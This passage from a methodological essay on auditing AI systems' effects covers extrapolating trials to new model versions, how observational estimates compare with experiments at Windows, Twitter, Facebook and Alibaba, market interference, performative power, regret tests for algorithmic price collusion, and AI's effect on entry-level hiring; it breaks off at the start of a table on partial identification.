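Even a perfect trial soon becomes out of date as AI systems change. The participants in the ChatGPT trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Repeating the trial for every release would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what an earlier trial can establish about a version that was not in it.

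Their main example is software that alerts doctors to patients at risk, but the companion chatbot's helpline message works the same way. Suppose a trial compares a version that shows the message when the distress score is above 0.7 with one that never shows it, and the company then wants to change the threshold.

Raising it to 0.9 causes little difficulty. The trial includes users above 0.9 who saw the message and users below 0.9 who did not, so the auditor can combine their outcomes. Lowering it to 0.5 is harder, because nobody with a score between 0.5 and 0.7 saw the message in either arm. Let these users make up 20% of the total. Another 70% score below 0.5, and 80% of them do well without the message. The remaining 10% score above 0.7, and half of them do well with it. The share of all users doing well under the new version is then

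0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (something between 0 and 1),

which is between 61% and 81%. If 65% of the middle group do well without the message, the old version achieves 74%, so the trial can't tell the auditor whether the new version is better.

The calculation so far supposes that people respond to the message in the same way whichever version displays it. They may not, because a system that raises many false alarms teaches people to ignore it. Chen and Oberst handle this with two assumptions:

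- For the same output, people do at least as well with a more accurate version as with a less accurate one.
- When the system does nothing, its accuracy makes no difference to the outcome.

The old outcomes for users who saw the message become a lower limit if the new version is more accurate than the old one, and an upper limit if it is less accurate. Chen and Oberst prove that the resulting ranges are as narrow as these assumptions allow.

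A trial with at least two versions of different accuracy can show that either assumption is false. The auditor compares outcomes among users to whom both versions would respond identically. If those users do worse with the more accurate version, the first assumption is false. If neither version would display the message to them and their outcomes still differ between versions, the second is false. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the assumptions hold for future versions. Including several versions also makes it more likely that one has already done what the next version will do, so Chen and Oberst recommend it.

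The method suits systems with a few possible outputs, such as alerts or diagnoses. Almost every chatbot reply is unique, so the range for a new language model would cover nearly every possible outcome. The auditor will usually need a new trial for a substantially new chatbot.

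## How observational estimates compare with experiments

Robins and colleagues proved that hidden confounding can hide or imitate an effect of any size, but their theorems don't establish how large the bias usually is. Someone who favours observational methods can accept the theorems and still expect the bias to be small once an auditor has adjusted for a rich log, while an experimentalist will expect it to be large. We can find out by comparing observational and experimental estimates where both exist. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, note that the two have sometimes agreed remarkably well for medical treatments, and less well for job training, voter mobilisation and online advertising.

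### The within-study comparison

A within-study comparison checks an observational estimate against a randomised one for the same treatment and a comparable population. A company can often get both estimates from one experiment, because not everyone offered the treatment takes it up.

Suppose the companion chatbot's company offers access to a random 1,000 people out of 2,000. Half of each group are in distress, and those with access decide for themselves whether to use it, with the same invented rates as before:

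| Group | People | Doing well a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Offered access and used it | 500 | 280 (56%) |
| Offered access and did not use it | 500 | 320 (64%) |
| Everyone offered access | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| Not offered access | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

The offer raises the share doing well by five percentage points. If it affects people only by leading them to use the chatbot, all of that gain comes from the half who did, so the effect on users is 5/0.5 = 10 points. An auditor who had only the first two rows would estimate −8 points, which is a bias of 18 points. The auditor can adjust for everything in the log and see how much of the bias disappears.

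Comparing an observational estimate with an experimental one works only if both measure the same thing. In the best-known early example, from 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde compared people from a job-training experiment with people from national surveys, most of whom had no use for the training. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) warns that results from studies like this are often ambiguous, because a gap between the two estimates can have causes other than confounding. A better design keeps the population, treatment and measurements the same and changes only how people come to receive the treatment.

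### A Windows feature released in two ways

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) comes close to that design. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for two weeks on a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. Users of the other devices could not turn it on. In a separate sample of 445,286 devices, users could choose whether to turn on the feature, and 4.5% had done so. These adopters used their devices for an average of 54 hours in two weeks, compared with 38 hours for everyone else.

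Young and Dillon studied two outcomes, which Microsoft has not fully disclosed. One is a general measure of device performance. Among devices for which adopting and not adopting were both reasonably likely, adopters scored 0.552 higher than other users. Adjusting for the recorded characteristics of devices and users reduced this difference to 0.206, compared with 0.210 in the experiment.

The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors are 0.056 and 0.077, so the comparison would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a remaining bias of 0.19, which is nearly as large as the effect.

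The experimental figure also depends on adjustment. Across all the devices in the experiment, the raw difference was 0.433, and adjusting for the same characteristics lowered it to 0.205. With random assignment and a sample this large, adjustment should barely change the estimate. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by the usual rule of thumb, but 49.5% of the devices that received the feature had highly engaged users, compared with 44.9% of the rest. About 11,500 devices received the feature, so that gap is roughly ten times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance. If the assignment favoured devices with highly engaged users, engagement could bias the experimental benchmark as well as the observational estimate it is supposed to check.

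The feature was designed to change the other outcome, which occurred on nearly 99% of devices without the feature. Young and Dillon estimated from users' own choices that the feature lowered this share by 54 percentage points, but in the experiment it fell by 43. All five adjustment methods they tried did barely better than the raw comparison.

Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. The recorded characteristics are a standard set that Microsoft uses in many analyses, and they barely predict the targeted outcome. The treatment may also have differed, because the feature had been available for some months and adopters may have had it for much longer than the two weeks of the experiment.

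Success on one outcome therefore did not predict success on the other, even though both involved the same devices, feature and recorded characteristics. A larger log would not have helped. An experiment with 41 devices in each arm has a standard error of at most 11 points, so on average it would be at least as accurate as an unlimited log with a bias of 11 points.

The observational data were more useful for identifying which devices the feature affected most. Young and Dillon divided the devices into groups by their specifications and use, and the estimates put the groups in the right order but overstated the effect in every group. In the least affected group, the estimated fall was 41 points, compared with 23 in the experiment.

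### Tuned models and a reassuring test

To adjust for many characteristics at once, Young and Dillon had to predict how likely each device was to adopt the feature and what outcome to expect with and without it. Flexible machine-learning models have settings that control how closely they fit the data. Tuning means choosing the settings that give the best predictions for devices the model has not seen.

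Tuning made a large difference to the estimates for general performance. With the worst-fitting models, adjustment was no better than the raw comparison. When Young and Dillon left a random forest, a popular method, at its default settings, it gave an estimate of −55 with a standard error of 84, because its estimated propensities produced very unstable weights. Because the propensities were predicted, the estimates lacked the protection that known propensities give.

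Discarding devices that were very unlikely to adopt the feature also helped. This removed 32% of the observational sample. Without this step, the adjusted estimate was 0.247, compared with 0.205 in the experiment.

Models that predicted unseen devices better generally also gave estimates closer to the truth, so an auditor can use predictive accuracy to choose among them without running an experiment. But tuning can't correct for a confounder that the log doesn't contain.

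Young and Dillon also tried a standard sensitivity test, which calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. The inaccurate estimate, for the targeted outcome, looked much more robust than the accurate one, for general performance. Reducing the first to zero would take a confounder that explained about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome, while 1.3% would be enough for the second.

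This happened because the test depends heavily on the size of the effect. The feature changed the targeted outcome by 3.6 standard deviations and general performance by only 0.03. An error of 11 points is too small to make a fall of 54 points look like no effect. The test correctly detected that the feature lowers the targeted outcome, but it did not detect the error in the size of the fall. That error matters to an auditor who has to weigh a harm against a benefit or decide whether a harm is large enough to act on.

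### Four settings on Twitter

Milli and colleagues had found much worse results on Twitter in four comparisons, each with millions of users. Each time, Twitter withheld a feature from a random control group. Everyone else received it by default, and between 1% and 10% of them opted out. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who opted out.

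They used four estimators: the raw difference, matching people with identical characteristics, regression, and propensity weighting. All four had the wrong sign in three of the four cases:

| Feature | Outcome | Experiment | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Time on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised emails | Time on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
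| Algorithmic timeline | Time on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocking of strangers | Decrease | Decrease, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

An auditor with only the observational data would have concluded that personalisation makes people spend less time on Twitter. The usual check would not have revealed a problem, because after weighting, the people who kept each feature and those who opted out were similar on almost all the recorded characteristics.

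The study adjusted for only twelve characteristics, including the age of the account, the number of followers and several privacy settings. None of them measured how much people had used Twitter just before they opted out. Milli and colleagues explain that they could not include this because people who never opted out have no opt-out date. The study is strong evidence that adjusting for a short list of account details is not enough, but it leaves open whether a much richer log would have been enough.

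### When people choose for themselves

Milli and colleagues think a short list of characteristics doesn't fully account for the problem. Suppose an algorithmic timeline improves Twitter for some people and worsens it for others. Those who dislike it will tend to opt out, which improves their experience, while those who like it stay longer. Users' preferences are therefore a confounder.

Adjustment requires a record of every confounder, including users' preferences. But an important reason to give users a choice is that nobody understands their preferences well enough to choose for them. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". A platform that could model its users well enough to meet this requirement would have less reason to offer them the choice.

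They accept that this isn't a formal contradiction, and Young and Dillon's first outcome suggests a way around it. Users chose the Windows feature freely, yet adjustment removed most of the bias in the estimate for general performance. An auditor needs a record of the reasons for a choice that also affect the outcome, not a complete model of why people choose. For device performance, those reasons may mostly be how heavily people use their computers. For wellbeing, they could include almost anything in a person's life, so the argument is a much greater threat to estimates of a companion chatbot's effect.

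### 663 advertising experiments on Facebook

If too few recorded characteristics were the main problem, Facebook's data should give much better estimates. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used more than 5,000 characteristics of each user to study 663 advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The characteristics included users' interests, recent activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's prediction of how they would respond to the ad. The median experiment had about 7.4 million users.

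For each ad, Facebook randomly chose a control group that would not be shown it. In the other group, typically 77% of people saw the ad, and Gordon and colleagues compared them with those who did not. They adjusted for differences between the two by matching people on their estimated probability of seeing the ad, and also by using double machine learning, which combines flexible predictions of exposure and outcome much like Young and Dillon's method.

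They measured the results as lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the rate of some action among people who see it. If 1% of them would have bought the product anyway and 1.05% do buy it, the lift is 5%. The median lifts were:

| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
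| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Across 1,673 combinations of experiment and outcome, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental estimate by a statistically significant amount in 75%. The method usually reduced the bias of the raw comparison, but removed at least four-fifths of that bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the stage. It increased the error in about one case in five.

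The estimates tended to be more accurate for ads aimed at a broad audience than for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also somewhat more accurate in larger experiments, perhaps because these contained more unexposed people who resembled the exposed ones. Even in these cases, the errors were still large.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the gap between observational and experimental estimates more to the data than to the models. Each time somebody opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction, and the outcome depends on who else is bidding at that moment and on constantly updated predictions about the user. Facebook did not record all of this for every auction. A person also has to be online to see an ad, and people who spend more time online tend to buy more there.

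This failure does not rule out replacing an experiment with knowledge of the system, because Gordon and colleagues did not have all the inputs to the system's choices. They cite 2021 work by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system, recorded the details of each auction and recovered the result of an experiment. They doubt that platforms will store this much information, since running an experiment is usually cheaper. For an auditor, thousands of facts about each user are a poor substitute for a record of the inputs the system had when it acted.

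### Comparisons involving language models

No such comparison for language models has yet matched the scale of the Facebook study, but an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba allows a small one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how, for four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service agents an assistant that suggested replies. The other agents worked without it.

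Someone without a control group might have compared the first group before and after they received the assistant. The study reports both these averages and the experimental estimates:

| Outcome | Before and after | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −2.6 seconds | −3.2 seconds |
| Length of the chat | −26.6 seconds | −5.7 seconds |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
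| Share of dissatisfied customers | −3 points | −1.2 points |

The before-and-after comparison was roughly right about the first outcome, but overstated the improvement in ratings more than twofold and the reduction in chat length more than fourfold. New agents improve with practice, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the experimental estimates also adjust for other variables and average the data differently.

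Comparing agents by how much they used the assistant would have introduced another bias. Use was voluntary, and agents with lower past ratings and longer chats used it more, so the assistant could easily have seemed to make service worse. The study avoids this bias by using randomly assigned access to estimate the effect of use, as in the example of the 2,000 people.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) takes the same approach to a hospital chatbot. Patients with access used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, and those who did were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. Dividing the effect of access by this 17% usage rate gives the effect of use, but also multiplies the sampling error by about six.

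The evidence on companion chatbots and wellbeing is still mostly observational. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, while those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The ChatGPT trial can't test either finding because everyone in it had a chatbot. An experiment would also need a stable definition of companionship use. Zhang and colleagues asked people for their one main purpose in the first survey but had them rate four purposes separately in the second.

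*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains why using a language model to simulate users can fail to provide the missing benchmark. If a prompt describes someone who has started using a companion chatbot, the model may answer as a lonely person would. Changing the treatment in the prompt then also changes the simulated person, which reintroduces the selection bias that the experiment was supposed to eliminate. The study found differences between simulated groups even on outcomes that the treatment could not have affected.

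### Correcting for the bias found in other studies

An auditor might hope to correct a new observational estimate by subtracting the typical bias found in many earlier comparisons with experiments. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, work out when this is possible. They model an experimental estimate as the true effect plus sampling error, and each observational estimate as the true effect plus a bias and sampling error.

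If the auditor knows nothing about the biases, the observational studies add nothing to the experiment. Suppose a small experiment finds that a chatbot raises the share of people doing well by 10 points, with a standard error of 5, and a hundred observational studies find an average fall of 8 points. The true effect could be 10 with an average bias of −18, or 2 with an average bias of −10. More observational studies would estimate the sum of the effect and the average bias more precisely, but could not separate the two.

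An auditor could make matters worse by estimating the average bias and its spread from these same studies, then treating the results as known. Wu and colleagues prove that this leaves the estimate of the effect equal to the experimental estimate but shrinks its reported uncertainty. If each observational result varies around the average by about 5 points, the reported standard error falls from 5 to 0.5, although the true error is as large as before.

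The auditor can run calibration studies, which apply the same observational method to effects known to be zero. For example, the auditor could compare chatbot users and non-users on hospital visits in the year before the users registered. The chatbot cannot have affected those visits, so any systematic difference is bias. With enough of these studies, the auditor can estimate the typical bias and correct for it.

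Calibration requires the biases in the calibration studies to come from the same distribution as the bias in the study of interest. Young and Dillon's results are a reason for caution, because they found no detectable bias for one outcome and a bias of 11 points for the other, even though the feature and the recorded characteristics were the same. The bias in estimates for hospital visits might likewise have little in common with the bias in estimates for wellbeing.

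The existing comparisons are also a selective sample, because they only cover treatments that someone could randomise. Those discussed here are mostly of features and ads that a company can easily switch on and off, with outcomes measurable within weeks. A similar check on the effects of a year of chatbot companionship would require keeping a random group of people away from the chatbot for a year. If a company did that, the auditor could use the experimental result directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to assume that people's reasons for confiding in a chatbot distort the comparison about as much as their reasons for seeing an ad or turning on a Windows feature. None of these studies can test that assumption.

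## Effects on markets, where users affect one another

An experiment is a good benchmark for observational estimates only if it measures the effect the auditor wants to know. In a market it often doesn't, because people compete for the same jobs, flats, customers and road space. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and makes its traffic worse. The prediction saves time for a driver who is the only one to have it, but it may not save anyone time if every driver has it.

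### Why randomising users measures the wrong quantity

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a company wants to know whether its AI writing assistant helps applicants find work. In this invented experiment, a coin toss decides which half can use it:

| Who has the assistant | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them: those with it | 500 | 60 (12%) |
| Half of them: those without it | 500 | 40 (8%) |
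| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Nobody | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

The experiment shows a benefit of four percentage points because people with the assistant took jobs from people without it. Employers still have only 100 jobs, so giving the assistant to everyone would leave the hiring rate at 10%.

Write w for the full list of who has the assistant, and Yᵢ(w) for person i's outcome under that list. Without interference, Yᵢ depends only on person i's own entry in the list. With interference, the effect on the market is the average of

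Yᵢ(everyone has it) − Yᵢ(nobody has it),

while the experiment estimates the gap between having and not having the assistant when half of the applicants have it. A larger experiment only narrows the interval around four points, although the effect on the market is zero. The four points do answer a different question, which is how much better off an applicant is with the assistant when half of the field has it.

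Interference can also make an effect look too small. If a companion chatbot led its users to see less of their friends, some friends in the control group would become lonelier too, and the comparison would understate the harm.

### Assigning whole markets

If people mostly compete within their own city, the auditor can give the assistant to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. People then compete mostly with others who have the same treatment, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups of cities is the effect on the market.

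This costs a great deal of precision. People in the same city share employers, rents and local news, so their outcomes are correlated. If N people live in markets of m people each, and the correlation between two people in the same market is ρ, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. For one million users in 20 markets with a correlation of 0.01, that is 1,000,000 / (1 + 49,999 × 0.01), or about 2,000.

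For an outcome that half of all people have, even a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same market means that market averages typically differ from the overall average by five percentage points. An experiment that assigned a million people individually, without interference, could detect an effect of 0.3 points with 80% power, while one that assigned 20 markets could detect an effect of about 6.5 points. Adding people to the same 20 markets doesn't help, because the effective sample size never exceeds 20/0.01 = 2,000. Detecting an effect of one point would take about 790 markets.

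A guarantee that holds whatever the true effect and distribution of outcomes requires even more data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the market averages, and with ten markets in each arm it only limits the error to 61 percentage points. Limiting the error to one point would take about 37,000 markets per arm, whereas an experiment without interference would take about 37,000 people per arm.

The auditor can recover some precision by comparing each market with its own past. If last year's outcomes explain 90% of the differences between markets, the remaining correlation is about 0.001, and the million users give as much precision as nearly 20,000 independent ones. Interference between markets is harder to remove, because people apply for jobs in neighbouring cities. Merging those cities into one market reduces the interference but leaves fewer markets to assign. A service with a single worldwide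 market has no second market to compare it with.

### Switching the system on and off

With only one market, the company can instead turn the system on for everyone on randomly chosen days and off on the others. This works well if the system's effects on the market appear within the day and don't carry over to later days.

Suppose a delivery app's new pricing system raises couriers' earnings by 3% on the day it runs and by another 2% the day after. Left on permanently, it would raise earnings by 5%. If a coin toss decides each day whether the system runs, on days and off days are equally likely to follow a day when it ran. The extra 2% therefore appears equally often in both groups, and comparing their average earnings gives an effect of 3% instead of 5%.

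Assigning whole weeks and discarding the first day of each would give the right answer, but eight weeks would then contain only eight periods instead of 56. Slower effects need longer periods. Tenants sign leases for a year, and people on X who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. Alternating days or weeks would measure very little of such effects.

### Performative power

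Instead of predicting where a market will settle, an auditor can measure how far one company is able to move the people in it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this ability as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over the participants u in a population U. F is the set of actions the company could take, such as changes to its ranking. z(u) is a participant's behaviour now, z_f(u) is their behaviour if the company took action f, and dist measures how different the two are.

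Like the steerability of consumption, this is a causal effect. Distances are never negative, so opposite changes don't cancel. If a new ranking made half of the viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average effect would be zero, but P would be at least one hour. P also refers to the most powerful action available, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P.

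The definition doesn't require the auditor to decide which companies belong to the market, a step that is often an obstacle in competition cases against digital platforms. Competition still affects P. In a stylised model by Hardt and colleagues, a monopolist's power is limited by how much better its service is than the alternatives, and two firms with interchangeable services have no power at equilibrium. They also stress that power is not the same as harm, and that inferring harm from power takes further argument.

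To obtain a lower bound in practice, they use the effect of display position, which is the change in how often people choose the top item if it swaps places with the one below. The argument has three steps:

1. The company ranks items by score, so a small change in scores could swap the top two items for every viewer. That swap is one of the actions in F, and P is at least as large as its effect.
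2. The swap changes how often people choose several items. The change for the top item alone can't exceed the total.
3. If what one person sees doesn't affect what another person chooses, the effect of swapping items for everyone is the average of the effects of swapping them for each person separately.

The third step assumes no interference. Hardt and colleagues apply the result to Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier regression discontinuity study of search advertising. In that study, moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second slot's average, so P is at least 0.0048.

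### An experiment on Google's search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results and demoting rival services. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated, without Google's help, how many clicks such a change can redirect, which is a question about performative power.

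The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. For each search, the extension randomly chose the normal page, a page with two of the top three results swapped, or one with adverts or shopping boxes hidden. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% were on Google.

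| Change on Google | Effect on clicks for the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | From 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Moved down two places | Down by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | Down by 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only searches that normally produce a shopping box, about 3% of the total. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this row in a thought experiment. Suppose 80% of a comparison site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places, and the average loss from demotion is four-fifths of 66%, or about 53%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

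The experiment relied on the assumption that altering a page doesn't change how the same person behaves in later searches. This is plausible for small changes that people don't notice. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse. The researchers had also contacted the participants personally, so the estimate from 45,625 clicks is precise for these 85 people but less certain for everyone else.

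Randomising individual searches works here because one person's click hardly depends on what another person sees, but it doesn't show how the market would respond. A demoted site might buy adverts, cut its prices or close, and each would affect shoppers who never saw the altered page.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing algorithms are a much harder case because sellers constantly respond to each other's prices. Nobody has assigned these algorithms at random to many real markets, and the best-known evidence comes from logs. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the database doesn't record which stations use it.

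The researchers inferred from a station's pricing whether it had adopted the software. They looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, by different amounts or faster after a rival's change. If several of these breaks happened at about the same time, they took this as a sign of new software. In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did.

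This pattern is more informative than the average because software that only cut costs or predicted demand better should also have helped stations without rivals. Comparing markets where neither, one or both stations adopted the software also treats the market as the unit, so the estimates include the effect of one station's software on the other.

Stations that choose to adopt may differ from the rest, so the researchers relied on decisions at brand headquarters. If most of a brand's other stations adopted, a given station probably did too, for reasons unrelated to its local conditions. The identifying assumption is that the brand's decision affects a station's margins only by making that station more likely to adopt. This would fail if the brand had introduced a loyalty scheme or a more aggressive pricing policy at the same time. The method for detecting adoption has a related weakness,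 since a station whose manager started to reprice more often by hand could be mistaken for one using the software. More price data would not solve either problem.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines electricity markets in which competing battery owners leave their bidding to the same few providers, and argues that a shared provider turns common information into correlated bids. It also cites Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that a shared rent-setting algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. But *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that prices may be lower when algorithms set both prices and advertising bids and consumers find it costly to search.

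In a laboratory, researchers can create many small markets and randomise each as a whole. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants built pricing rules that competed with one another. The researchers varied features found in commercial software, including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these features raised prices, because participants set higher starting prices and designed more cooperative rules. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45% and 86% did so, but there was only limited evidence of more collusion. People often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. These experiments show ways software can raise prices, but they can't establish how much it raised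 the price of petrol in Germany.

### Testing a seller's regret

A regulator may not need to know the effect on the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking whether each seller's prices served its own interests, given what its rivals were charging. A colluding seller keeps its price high even though it could earn more at that moment by undercutting the others.

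The test measures this missed profit. If a seller with cost c charges p in round t and sells x_t(p) units, its profit is u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p). Its calibrated regret over T rounds is

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ E[u_t(σ(p)) − u_t(p)],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.52 instead". Regret is close to zero if no such rule would have earned noticeably more.

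In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers instead collude at 0.60 and 0.66, the first earns about 0.171 per buyer. It could earn 0.177 by cutting its own price to 0.52, so its regret is 0.006.

Sales at prices the seller didn't charge are missing from the log, but many pricing algorithms choose prices partly at random, so the regulator can estimate the missing sales by inverse-propensity weighting:

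1. The seller logs each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which it chose every possible price.
2. The regulator uses these probabilities to estimate sales at each price.
3. For each price the seller used, the regulator finds the most profitable replacement and adds up the gains.
4. The regulator repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The seller passes if this regret plus a margin of error is no more than 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator is willing to tolerate.

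With k possible prices, a highest price of p̄ and a probability of at least π for every price, the test needs

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds. A seller whose regret is at most r then passes with probability 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r for every plausible cost fails with probability 1 − α. This is a uniform guarantee. It requires no model of demand or of the rivals' strategies, and it holds even if someone manipulates demand to mislead the algorithm.

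The numbers are forbidding, though. Take ten prices up to 1, a probability of at least 1% for each, and 95% confidence:

| Tolerated regret (r) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8 billion |
| 0.003 | 1.9 trillion |

Detecting the two colluding sellers, with a regret of 0.006, takes the second of these. A petrol station that changed its price every minute would need over three million years to complete that many rounds. The formula relies on the range of the weighted outcomes, as Hoeffding's inequality does, so a bound based on their variance would probably require far fewer rounds. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) accept that their bound is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

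Their refined test also no longer requires sellers to charge every price some of the time. For a price the seller never charges, the regulator assumes the highest sales compatible with the data, given that raising a price never increases sales. A seller passes only if its regret is low even under this assumption.

A weaker test would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single fixed price. Hartline and colleagues (2024) show how a colluding seller could pass it. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more, but the seller would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

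The test's main weakness is that its result depends on the cost assumed for the seller. In simulations for the 2025 paper, a common learning algorithm settled on prices of about 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive level. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A regulator who allowed for costs that high and set the limit at 0.006 would therefore have passed the seller. The test could also fail an honest seller that used a poor algorithm.

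If every seller's regret goes to zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its own price given what that price reveals about the others. This excludes the kind of collusion described above, but doesn't establish that algorithms left prices unchanged. Even the competitive price in the example is five times the first seller's cost. To find out whether prices were lower before sellers adopted the software, a regulator still has to compare markets.

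*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring low calibrated regret by law, because regulators can check it without seeing a company's source code. New rules in California and New York instead try to stop algorithms from sharing information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for a broad class of algorithms this aim conflicts with learning to compete. In some games, algorithms that make full use of their own past results inevitably generate information that is valuable to the players, even if they observe nothing else. A rule against all such information would therefore also prohibit competitive algorithms. The tests regulators can run also depend on what they can see, which ranges from complete code and training data to part of a price history,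 according to *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026).

### Has generative AI reduced entry-level hiring?

In the labour market, the dispute is about the effect itself, so there is no equivalent of the regret test. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-level shocks. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied US firms that had advertised for staff to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people.

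Other researchers found little or no effect that year. A team from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier technological shifts, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

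These results don't strictly contradict each other, since a fall among young programmers could barely register in national totals. The cause of the fall is harder to establish, because software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to economic conditions. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Adjusting for shocks to each firm removes whatever affects all its staff equally, but not the effect of a decision to stop hiring junior programmers while money is tight. The payroll records would therefore look much the same whether AI or these economic changes caused the fall.

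Interference adds to the difficulty, because one firm's adoption of AI can change another firm's hiring. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 100 don't, and each used to hire ten juniors a year. The adopters now hire eight each, and the other firms hire the 200 juniors who miss out, bringing their own hiring to twelve each. Adopters hire a third fewer juniors than the others, yet total hiring is still 2,000. A national total avoids this double counting, but there is only one national labour market, and much else in it changed after 2022.

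All four studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the more capable systems of 2026 are affecting hiring. Randomly giving AI tools to some employers would produce the same double counting as comparing adopters with other firms. Randomly giving them to whole local labour markets would avoid much of it, but employers almost everywhere can already buy the tools, so control markets would be hard to find.

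## What an auditor can truthfully certify

The dispute over AI and entry-level hiring persists because every estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. An auditor must make the same kind of assumption and then sign a statement. If that statement is a single number, readers can easily miss the assumption behind it, and two honest auditors with the same log can sign different numbers because they assumed different things.

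The auditor can instead report the whole range of effects compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, which is called partial identification. The auditor starts with the range that the log supports on its own, then shows how much each further assumption narrows it. Critics rightly complain that these ranges are often too wide to act on, but a narrower range that rests on an unstated assumption is no better, and a wide one gives a regulator a reason to ask for better evidence.

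### The range without assumptions about confounding

Suppose 30% of the people who register with the companion chatbot use it. Within a year, 20% of users and 10% of non-users come to some serious harm. Out of 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Came to harm | Did not | Total |
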